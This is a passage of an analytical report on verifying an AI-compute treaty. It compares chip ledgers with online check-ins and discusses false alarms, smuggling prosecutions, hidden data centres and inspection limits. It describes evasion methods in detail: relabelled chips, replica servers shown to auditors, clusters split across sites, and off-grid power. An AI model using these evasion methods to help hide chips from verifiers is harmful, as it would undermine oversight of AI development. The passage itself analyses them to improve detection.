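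If good records explained 90 per cent of the 137 innocent silences a day, about 14 would remain, and two-thirds of the unexplained cases would be real diversions. If they explained 99 per cent, that share would be 95 per cent. But this works only if thieves can't obtain records too, because a false destruction certificate would remove a stolen chip from the unexplained cases.

### How long to wait

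Chips also fall silent temporarily during repairs. No public source gives a full distribution of repair times, so any calculation needs assumptions. Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026) use illustrative averages of 30 minutes for automated repairs and three days for manual ones in *AIReSim*, a simulator of large AI clusters. They assume that repair times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a manual repair lasts longer than *G* days is e<sup>−*G*/3</sup>.

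Suppose interruptions occur at Meta's rate, each silences an eight-chip server, and one in ten needs manual repair. About 230 chips a day would then enter repair. The table combines these chips with the 137 permanent failures and 27 diversions. It assumes hourly check-ins, so the detection time is almost the same as the grace period. The last column again uses the ban threshold and chip speed from MIRI's draft treaty.

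| Grace period | Alarms a day from repairs | All alarms a day | Share from diverted chips | H100s that could finish a banned run first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 165 | 329 | 8% | 11,600 |
| 3 days | 85 | 249 | 11% | 3,900 |
| 7 days | 22 | 187 | 15% | 1,700 |
| 14 days | 2 | 167 | 16% | 830 |
| 30 days | Fewer than 1 | 164 | 17% | 390 |

Extending the grace period from one day to 14 halves the number of alarms. It also gives a thief 13 more days, so a banned run needs only about a fourteenth as many chips to finish within the grace period. Extending it from 14 days to 30 removes only about two more alarms a day, because nearly all the remaining false alarms come from chips that will never work again.

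An exponential distribution probably understates how often long waits occur. If 5 per cent of the manual repairs waited an average of 30 days for a part, a 14-day grace period would produce about seven more alarms a day. Owners could prevent most of these alarms by reporting each repair when it began. The verifier could then pause the grace period for that chip, though it would need to check occasionally that the chip was in the repair shop.

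### Looking for an excess at one site

A verifier can count silent chips by site instead of treating each one as a separate case. If the million chips were split evenly among 100 sites, about ten chips at each site would fall permanently silent every week without any diversion. If the 10,000 diversions a year all happened at one site, its weekly total would jump from 10 to about 200, which would be obvious. If thieves spread them evenly across the sites, each site's total would rise only from 10 to 12, and an honest site often has a week with 12.

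The excess becomes visible if the verifier adds it up over many weeks. A standard method is the *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score for each site:

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*)

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of chips that fell silent in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance set between the normal weekly rate and the rate that would worry the verifier. The score rises in weeks with more than *k* silences and falls in weeks with fewer, but never drops below zero. The verifier raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen limit.

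The best allowance for detecting a rise from 10 to 12 a week is about 11. With a limit of 38, an honest site would average at least 1,024 weeks between false alarms if its chips failed independently at a steady rate, so the 100 sites together would produce at most about five false alarms a year. If theft raised the count to 12 a week, a site's score would rise by about one a week and reach the limit after roughly 37 weeks.

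That is slow, but much faster than judging each week by itself. A one-week test with equally rare false alarms would need a threshold of 22 silent chips, and a site losing two extra chips a week would reach that only about once in three years. Still, the thieves could take around 7,400 chips from the 100 sites in 37 weeks.

Adding the sites together would reveal extra silences much faster if the normal rate were constant, but it changes. At a constant rate of about 1,000 permanent silences a week across the whole fleet, with a standard deviation of about 32, an extra 200 would stand out within a week. On one of Meta's research clusters, failures ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). Some of the increase came from a few bad servers, and some from a new health check that detected faults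 the operators had previously missed. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta introduced a new AMD chip, its training-failure rate more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed early problems.

A 20 per cent rise across the fleet could therefore come from a bad firmware update. The verifier could compare each site with others that have chips of the same model and age, but that won't reveal thieves who take a few chips from every site. Updating the normal rate from each site's recent history is also risky, because a patient thief could increase the losses gradually until they looked normal.

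Failures also tend to be concentrated in particular servers. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. If eight chips go silent because one motherboard breaks, they should count as one event. Otherwise, the test will raise far more false alarms than calculated.

### When a whole site goes dark

If a storm cuts power to one of the 10,000-chip sites for longer than the grace period, the verifier receives 10,000 alarms, as many as permanent failures across the whole fleet would cause in 73 days. The site's CUSUM score rises far above its limit.

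A simple threshold on the number of silent chips can't distinguish theft from a power cut. If it is low enough to detect the theft of 500 chips, every long power cut will set it off, but if the verifier raises it enough to ignore power cuts, thieves could take every chip in the building without causing an alarm. If the verifier instead excused any silence that coincided with a power cut, a dishonest owner could move chips during one, or switch off the power deliberately to create the opportunity.

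It would make more sense to treat the blackout as one event and investigate its cause. The electricity company can confirm a power cut, and its other customers nearby should have lost power too. When the power comes back, the verifier can count the chips that are still silent. If 9,500 check in within a day and 500 don't, the blackout no longer explains the 500. A few of those may have failed when the power came back on, but an inspector can ask to see them.

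The silence of a whole site also justifies a shorter grace period than the silence of a single chip, because one visit could resolve 10,000 alarms and the potential loss is much larger. Grouping alarms by site would let the verifier wait two weeks for one chip in a repair shop but send someone to a silent data centre within a day or two.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Chips that have never been installed are also silent, even if they haven't been diverted. In November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). The US government had approved sales to some Chinese companies, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports because it was reluctant to rely more on American technology. The chips can't easily be installed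 in Hong Kong instead, because it can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

The serial numbers, owners and warehouse addresses of these chips could all be on record, but a chip in a crate can't send a message. If a check-in system had required them to report within 60 days of leaving the factory, with 14 days' grace, the stockpile could have caused 600,000 alarms. That is as many as permanent failures in the million-chip fleet would cause in 12 years. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have diverted a similar amount of computing power in total, equivalent to 660,000 chips. The number of silent chips alone would therefore not show whether they were licensed chips in a warehouse or smuggled ones.

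The verifier could mark the chips as stored and stop expecting messages from them. But a stored chip is already silent, so the verifier would see no change if someone stole it. The temptation to steal would be strong. Reuters' sources said that middlemen had already moved small numbers of H200s by roundabout routes. One source said that by late October, sellers on the mainland were asking over 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, roughly triple the price a year earlier. To notice a theft from the warehouse before the chips were due to be installed, the verifier would have to seal the crates and send someone to count them.

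## How have smuggled chips been detected so far?

No treaty verifier has tried either method on AI chips, so most of the evidence about how diversion happens and how it is detected comes from smuggling into China.

### How many chips smugglers have taken

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from repeated simulations that drew each uncertain number at random. The simulations covered two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy large lots directly and send some of them on. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000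 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which most likely comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. The same estimate is 660,000 in H100-equivalents because many of the chips were newer, faster models.

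Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first counted chips in publicly alleged diversions, reduced the count to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled it up to allow for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, would sell 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to 146,000.

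That is close to CNAS's median, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for sellers and sales from CNAS. A third estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from CNAS's figure for 2024. If CNAS was wrong about the size of the Chinese market, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

### Why the known cases are a minimum

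Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that the more than ten known smuggling schemes are only a minimum, since nobody knows how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions totals about 157,000 chips. Two entries, the Super Micro servers and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 83 per cent of them. Small dealers hardly appear on the list, although newspaper reporters found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024.

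Epoch AI thinks the true number is almost certainly higher than the list's total. The total could still be too high, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

How far the true total exceeds the known cases depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median guess is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that known schemes did deliver 150,000 H100-equivalents to China. The total would then be about 190,000 if investigators and journalists had found 80 per cent of all smuggling, or 1.5 million if they had found 10 per cent.

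Some of the evidence comes from simple reconciliation. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports. Chips can be counted individually, so measurement error can't explain a gap that large, but chips in transit or storage might. Epoch AI treats any number of smuggled chips from zero to 50,000 as possible.

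Customs records show a similar gap between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, though trade figures can also differ because countries classify goods differently. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the last of those shipments.

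### Fake servers with real labels

The largest US prosecution concerns about $2.5 billion worth of servers. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

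Prosecutors allege that the three men had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers in its own name. The manufacturer shipped them through Taiwan to that company, so the shipping records were accurate up to that point. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The scheme allegedly diverted $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks in spring 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's count, that is about 16,000 chips, more than the smallest violation that Baker considered serious.

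As the buyer's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it had bought.

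According to the charges, the defendants displayed thousands of non-working replicas at the buyer's storage sites, including for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Before a US Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers and attaching them to replicas.

According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, 29 months before the charges. Investigators must have learned of it before the charges, but the department did not explain in its announcement what first alerted them.

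### Real chips with fake labels

Another network diverted chips before they left the United States. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, describes how buyers claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. The chips went to warehouses where workers covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with those of SANDKYAN, an apparently fictitious company. Export papers listed the goods as "adapters" bound for a freight facility near Toronto's airport. On one pallet, agents found an invoice for 100 H200s that an Australian company had supposedly bought for delivery to Australia.

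Agents learned of this shipment from a person, not from a discrepancy in the records. They were already investigating the network when a representative of a logistics firm told them in an interview on 10 May 2025 about pallets at a warehouse in New Jersey. Two days later an undercover agent watched workers change the labels, and one worker told the agent it was for "export purposes". On 13 May, about 18 months after the conspiracy allegedly began, agents detained goods worth more than $30 million.

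According to a second agent's statement (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*), the smugglers at first thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered $1 million to get them back. After receiving an official detention notice, they allegedly prepared a false story about the customer.

In the same operation, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of these chips as having reached China.

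False destinations also appear in later cases. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes charges against a technology company owner who allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Sometimes the seller notices before delivery. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to get chips to China through Thailand (the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). Nvidia said its checks on customers had worked and it had supplied no chips to the would-be smugglers, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

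Sellers' own checks depend on the people who run them. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, and described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). If Nvidia kept the chip registry, a corrupt manager might be able to alter the records meant to reveal smuggling.

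### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei allegedly bought more than 2 million chips through front companies. TSMC made the dies, recorded them and sold them to what looked like an ordinary customer, so the case involved no theft from the factory. In October 2024 TSMC said it had alerted the US government to a potential violation. By April 2025 a US investigation was under way that could lead to a fine of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters reports that CNAS cites.

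At 42 working dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, 2 million dies would fill about 48,000 wafers. It would have been very hard to hide that many from TSMC's production logs, but nobody needed to. An inspector could have checked the blank wafers, the machines' running time and the yield, and found that everything balanced.

### Trackers and end-use checks

US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a theft in transit, when a crated chip can't check in. But the tracker may be separated from the chips. In a scheme like the one alleged against Liaw, Chang and Sun, a tracker in the original packaging would probably have stayed behind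 when the servers were repacked, while one inside a server might have gone to China.

Any success rate for these trackers would be hard to apply to ordinary trade, because the authorities chose shipments they already suspected. Trackers placed at random would probably find far fewer smugglers.

In an overseas *end-use check*, an official visits the stated buyer and asks to see the goods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, combines these visits with trade data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures. The visits can reach only a small part of the market. Even if BIS devoted all its checks to AI chips, it would make only about a twelfth of the visits needed under Aarne and Grunewald's scheme.

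Smugglers may also have time to prepare for inspections. Allen's *Written Testimony* quotes a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection had copied serial numbers and attached them to other servers. The Super Micro defendants allegedly tried much the same thing a year later. The Commerce Department inspection in that case came about seven months after the $510 million of servers had gone to China.

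BIS's budget also limits what it can detect. It had about $55 million a year for export enforcement, while CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

### Would a ledger or a check-in have been faster?

The table estimates when each method might have raised an alarm, inferred from the case histories because neither system was operating. The ledger estimates are based on an assumed 40-day deadline for buyers to confirm receipt (ten days for delivery and 30 for late paperwork) and assumed inspections every 90 days. The check-in estimates are based on the earlier example of 60 days to install a chip and a 14-day grace period.

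| Case | What happened | Inferred ledger alarm | Inferred check-in alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Sales from 2024; charges in March 2026 | First site visit, if inspectors read the chips electronically | 74 days after shipment, unless the verifier excuses stored chips |
| Hsu's exports | Began in October 2024; ended in May 2025 | By about 10 December 2024, if nobody forged a receipt | By about 13 January 2025 |
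| Huawei's dies | TSMC alerted the US in October 2024 | When the dies failed to appear at a declared site, if the fab had recorded them as AI chips | None, unless the fab enrolled every die |
| Orders through Thailand | Nvidia says it supplied no chips | None needed | None needed |

In Hsu's case, both methods would probably have raised an alarm four or five months before agents detained the goods in New Jersey. The ledger's advantage depends on an honest delivery receipt. A buyer willing to lie about the customer might also have confirmed delivery to an empty office, and the ledger would then have raised no alarm until an inspector visited.

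The Super Micro case is less clear, because the Southeast Asian buyer did receive the servers. A ledger that relied on receipts would have balanced, and a site visit would have found nothing wrong if inspectors only counted boxes and read stickers. But prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China. If half were missing, an electronic identity check of five randomly chosen chips would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

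The replicas couldn't have signed a check-in message either, but the buyer claimed to be keeping the servers in warehouses, where genuine ones would also have sent no messages. If a verifier excused stored chips from checking in, as it might have to for the stockpile in Hong Kong, these smugglers could have used storage to explain the missing messages. Someone would have had to unpack a few servers and switch them on to test that explanation.

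Who receives the alarm also matters. In the Super Micro case, people inside the company allegedly got around its compliance team's holds. A missed check-in would have directly alerted an outside verifier, whom a sales manager could not overrule. An independent auditor's ledger would have the same advantage, as long as the seller's staff couldn't choose the auditor.

Check-ins would have been nearly useless for detecting the Huawei dies, because Huawei was having its own chips made and would have had no reason to install keys that reported to a foreign server. A ledger might have worked, but only if inspectors at the fab had recognised the dies as parts of AI chips, whatever the customer called them.

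### When the state is hiding the chips

Export controls restrict where chips go, so a server that is legal to use in Malaysia becomes contraband if someone ships it to Shanghai. A treaty on AI computing would also cover chips that a government had bought legally or made at home, and the violation would be failing to report them. Trackers and customs records are little help in finding chips that never cross a border.

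Much of the evidence about smuggling also exists because China has little reason to hide it. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, according to Epoch AI, so dealers advertise them and journalists can interview the sellers. Chinese customs officials recorded server imports that Malaysia had not recorded as exports. A government breaking a treaty could keep its chips off the market and falsify its customs figures.

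A state hiding chips on its own territory could also keep foreign agents away from the people who might talk. The New Jersey seizure depended on a cooperative logistics firm and on US agents who could enter the warehouse and remove the goods. Treaty inspectors might have a right to visit declared sites, but they could hardly send an undercover agent into a military depot. Epoch AI's guess that a quarter of smuggling gets detected is therefore probably too high for chips hidden this way.

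## Which undeclared chips would each method miss?

Production reconciliation depends on a list of chips made, and check-ins depend on a list of chips enrolled. Both lists may omit legacy chips, chips from unreported production lines, chips in countries outside the agreement, and holdings too small to declare.

### Legacy chips

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 20.7 million AI chips sold between the start of 2022 and late 2025, which together have the computing power of about 18 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the total was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which only about 16 million were running. Computing capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

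The accounts kept under an agreement would begin with an inventory of these chips. The table shows how much computing power a small error in that inventory would leave out.

| Error in opening inventory | H100-equivalents left out of 20 million | H100-equivalents left out of 50 million | Clusters of 16 that the smaller loss could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 25,000 | 625 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 50,000 | 1,250 |
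| 1% | 200,000 | 500,000 | 12,500 |
| 5% | 1 million | 2.5 million | 62,500 |
| 10% | 2 million | 5 million | 125,000 |

An error of one part in 2,000 would therefore be enough to hide the smallest violation that Baker's 2023 study considered serious.

Outsiders can't get near that precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 per cent intervals that mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The Nvidia figures are the most certain, but the interval for the B300 in the third quarter of 2025 still runs from 461,000 chips to 638,000. Estimates for most of Nvidia's recent quarters are uncertain by about 15 per cent either way. If those errors were independent, they would largely cancel, leaving Nvidia's total uncertain by about 4 per cent, or more than 400,000 H100-equivalents. If a single wrong assumption about prices skewed them all the same way,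 the total would be off by about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

The manufacturers know much more than Epoch AI does. If Nvidia gave the verifier its serial-number records, the count of chips made could be almost exact. It would be harder to work out where each chip went after its first sale and whether it still exists. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s, the generation before the H100, in 2022 and 2023. If their owners said they had scrapped a tenth of them before the rules began, no inspector would have been there to confirm it. Those 100,000 chips would have the computing power of about 32,000 H100s.

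If the opening inventory omits a hidden chip, later balances wouldn't reveal it, because the chip would also be missing from the closing inventory and the material unaccounted for would be zero. The verifier would discover the chip only by comparing the inventory with the manufacturer's records, or if the chip turned up in a rack or a repair shop.

Check-ins have a similar gap, because a chip that nobody enrolled has no deadline to miss. For H100s, though, the verifier could start from Nvidia's certificate records and give every chip a deadline for its first message. Nvidia sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s. If between 0.45 and 5 per cent of them failed each year for two years, between 39,000 and 420,000 would miss check-ins because they had broken. A state could hide a large cluster among the failed ones.

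Hidden chips become a smaller share of the total stock over time, but not necessarily less dangerous. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 but would need only about 1,000 two years later because training methods improve. Chips wear out far more slowly than these methods improve, so a hidden cluster could train increasingly capable models for years.

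### Unreported production

Both methods would miss chips from a secret factory, because nobody would have declared the wafers or enrolled the chips. The factory could also leave out the hardware that signs check-in messages.

The verifier's main advantage is that there are few places to watch. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips. A hidden line inside one of them is more plausible than a secret fab, but outside estimates of output are too rough to reveal it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 150,000 Ascend 910C chips a quarter in 2025, with a range of 125,000 to 175,000, and warns against taking that range too literally. A secret line making 10,000 a quarter would be well within that uncertainty, and in a year it would produce the equivalent of about 31,000 H100s.

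Inspectors with access to the fab could do better by counting wafers and dies with the methods described earlier. Without access, the verifier would depend on suppliers' records and on people who worked at the fab.

### Countries outside the agreement

A country that hasn't joined doesn't have to give the verifier records or access. If China stayed out, for example, the gap in coverage would include all the chips Huawei makes for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei add up to 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025, which account for about 4 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's data.

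Check-ins do have an advantage for chips that a member exports to such a country. The seller could make regular check-ins a condition of sale, and the verifier would have some evidence of where the chips were without sending anyone to look. With production reconciliation, the verifier would lose track of the chips at the border unless the buyer agreed to inspections.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a country outside the agreement could also rent its chips to a member. No chip would move, so neither a chip count nor a location check would reveal anything wrong. They suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative countries, which would reduce the problem but wouldn't help with chips already abroad.

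### Small holdings

Under a consolidation rule such as MIRI's, an owner of 16 or fewer H100s doesn't have to declare them, so the site inventories would omit those chips by design. The factory's list might still include them, in which case the verifier would know that the chips existed but not whether 10,000 of them belonged to 10,000 hobbyists or to one government.

A check-in rule could apply to a single chip, so it suits small holdings much better. But the verifier would have to deal with thousands of small owners who have no staff to answer queries about a broken router. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could exempt users of small numbers of chips from checks on where those chips have been.

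Some hardware may not count as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in US export controls, which depends on a chip's performance and on whether its maker markets it for data centres. If someone found a way to train large models on pooled gaming chips, neither method would cover them. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to gather enough of these chips.

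### Deceiving the verifier

Even chips on the list can go undetected if someone deceives the verifier. An owner can substitute something else for the chip in a physical inventory, or fake a check-in with a stolen chip identity.

Each substitute hides one chip, so hiding 10,000 chips takes 10,000 substitutes, and detecting any one of them could expose the scheme. If an inspector had only a 10 per cent chance of recognising each substitute, and the chances were independent, examining 50 substitutes would expose the scheme 99.5 per cent of the time.

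One stolen identity also hides only one chip. But chips of the same model share a design, so a weakness found in one may exist in millions. In that case the checks are no longer independent, so repeating them 50 times is no better than checking once. The closest equivalent in a physical inventory is a corrupted registry, which could also hide many chips, but inspectors can repair it by recounting the chips.

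Hardware flaws are much harder to repair. Manufacturers can fix some with firmware updates, but they usually can't change a chip's circuits after making it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think a determined state could probably defeat the security features of current and next-generation AI chips, partly because individual researchers with small budgets have defeated similar features in leading companies' products.

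### Known clusters and hidden ones

Baker and colleagues treat accounting for known clusters and detecting hidden ones as separate tasks. In a known cluster, the verifier checks that the owner's declared work explains all the computing the chips did. To rule out hidden clusters, the verifier has to look for undeclared chips in known data centres and for undeclared sites.

A cheat will choose whichever route is less likely to be discovered. Suppose the verifier would catch 95 per cent of secret jobs on known clusters but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters. A cheat would then build a hidden cluster, so the regime's effective detection probability would be 30 per cent.

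Their scheme has six layers, each of which is meant to handle both tasks without relying on the others.

| Layer | Accounting for known clusters | Guarding against hidden ones | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips sign records of their work | Chips refuse forbidden work | Today's features are probably breakable |
| Network taps | Devices log data passing between chips | Locked servers refuse forbidden work | The best taps need redesigned hardware |
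| Analogue sensors | Power use has to match the declared work | Inspectors trace a sample of chips from factory to destruction | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report secret jobs | Staff report secret sites | Cheats can pick loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on known sites | Agencies look for secret sites | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

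Baker and colleagues note that locked servers and chip tracing could swap places in this arrangement. Chip tracing is essentially production reconciliation, and they describe existing chips as a challenge for it. Locked servers, which refuse forbidden work, resemble the expiring licences discussed earlier and can't stop chips made without the lock. Detecting existing chips and secret factories therefore depends largely on the three of the six layers that rely on people and spies.

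The scheme's threshold is a number of chips, wherever they are, not the size of a building. It is meant for thousands of high-end chips under one owner's control, running for several months. Baker and colleagues add that it might be practical to watch only much larger operations, with hundreds of thousands of chips. A 17-chip violation of MIRI's rule is far below either level. Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheater could combine a small secret job on known chips with a small hidden cluster, and they suggest setting the threshold for each at half the total that matters.

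### Searching for hidden data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find large AI data centres from public information. They usually begin with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

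This has worked fairly well. On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Public analysts can also study sites in countries that would rather keep them private. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it argued that the chillers such sites need are too big to hide easily.

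But most of these owners weren't hiding, and many had announced their plans. Epoch AI's database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, which explains part of the shortfall. Even so, roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity is in places the database doesn't cover. Some large sites also look ordinary from above. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

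The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one layer of treaty verification but concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities. At the 1.2 kilowatts per chip that Scher and Thiergart's figures imply, such a site would hold at least 42,000 to 83,000 H100s. Satellites also can't photograph chips indoors. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time, so a data centre that declared 80,000 H100s might hold another 30,000 without looking suspicious.

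Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from manufacture to searching for data centres, mainly because a state could split a large training run among many sites. If 100,000 H100s were divided equally among twenty sites, each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. A government could easily afford this arrangement even if it cost 30 per cent more than a single site.

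Electricity records wouldn't narrow the search much. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and more than 80 per cent of data-centre power was used for work other than AI. A state could also avoid the public grid, for example by using naval reactors. The US Navy alone has at least 100, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more. The search also gets harder every year, because new chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's. After three years at that pace, a 6-megawatt site could match 20,000 H100s.

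For new chips from known factories, Scher and Thiergart have the better argument, because a verifier can watch 20 fabs more closely than thousands of buildings. Their argument doesn't extend to legacy chips or a secret factory's output, because the verifier would have no manufacturing records with which to trace them. A search that finds only the largest sites may therefore still be worth doing.

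### Insiders, spies and challenge inspections

Hiding a cluster also means keeping many people quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 94 per cent. With only 30 people, it falls to 26 per cent. A government could lower that chance further by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely.

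AI may reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Baker and colleagues expect that even a highly automated project would need managers and people to build and maintain the data centre, who might know less about what it was for.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and follow purchases of cooling equipment without the suspected state's cooperation. Efforts to avoid one kind of detection may create evidence of another kind. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites and has to hire one of the few companies that know how. But an agency may refuse to reveal its evidence, leaving other governments to take its word.

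A *challenge inspection* could show whether a suspected site holds undeclared chips. Inspectors would visit a site that the state had not declared, at short notice, because another government suspected it. They would need a good tip to choose the site. If they visited 20 sites a year, chosen at random from the 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, they would have a 4 per cent chance each year of finding the hidden cluster, assuming it was in one of them.

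If inspectors had a precise address, those enforcing consolidation would only have to count the chips there, while those relying on check-ins would also have to show that the chips should have been reporting. The state might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that other governments could then presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

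## Which method detects diversion sooner and with fewer false alarms?

The most extensive comparison so far favours check-ins. *Tracking AI Chips* (Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, CSET, September 2026) compares ways to locate exported AI chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based location verification in any scenario.

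### CSET's simulation

The researchers assessed five methods: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory-management software and geolocation. They judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation pings met all four criteria, so the simulation compared those two. The other three fell short on security, which counts against CNAS's proposal that owners post selected chips to inspectors.

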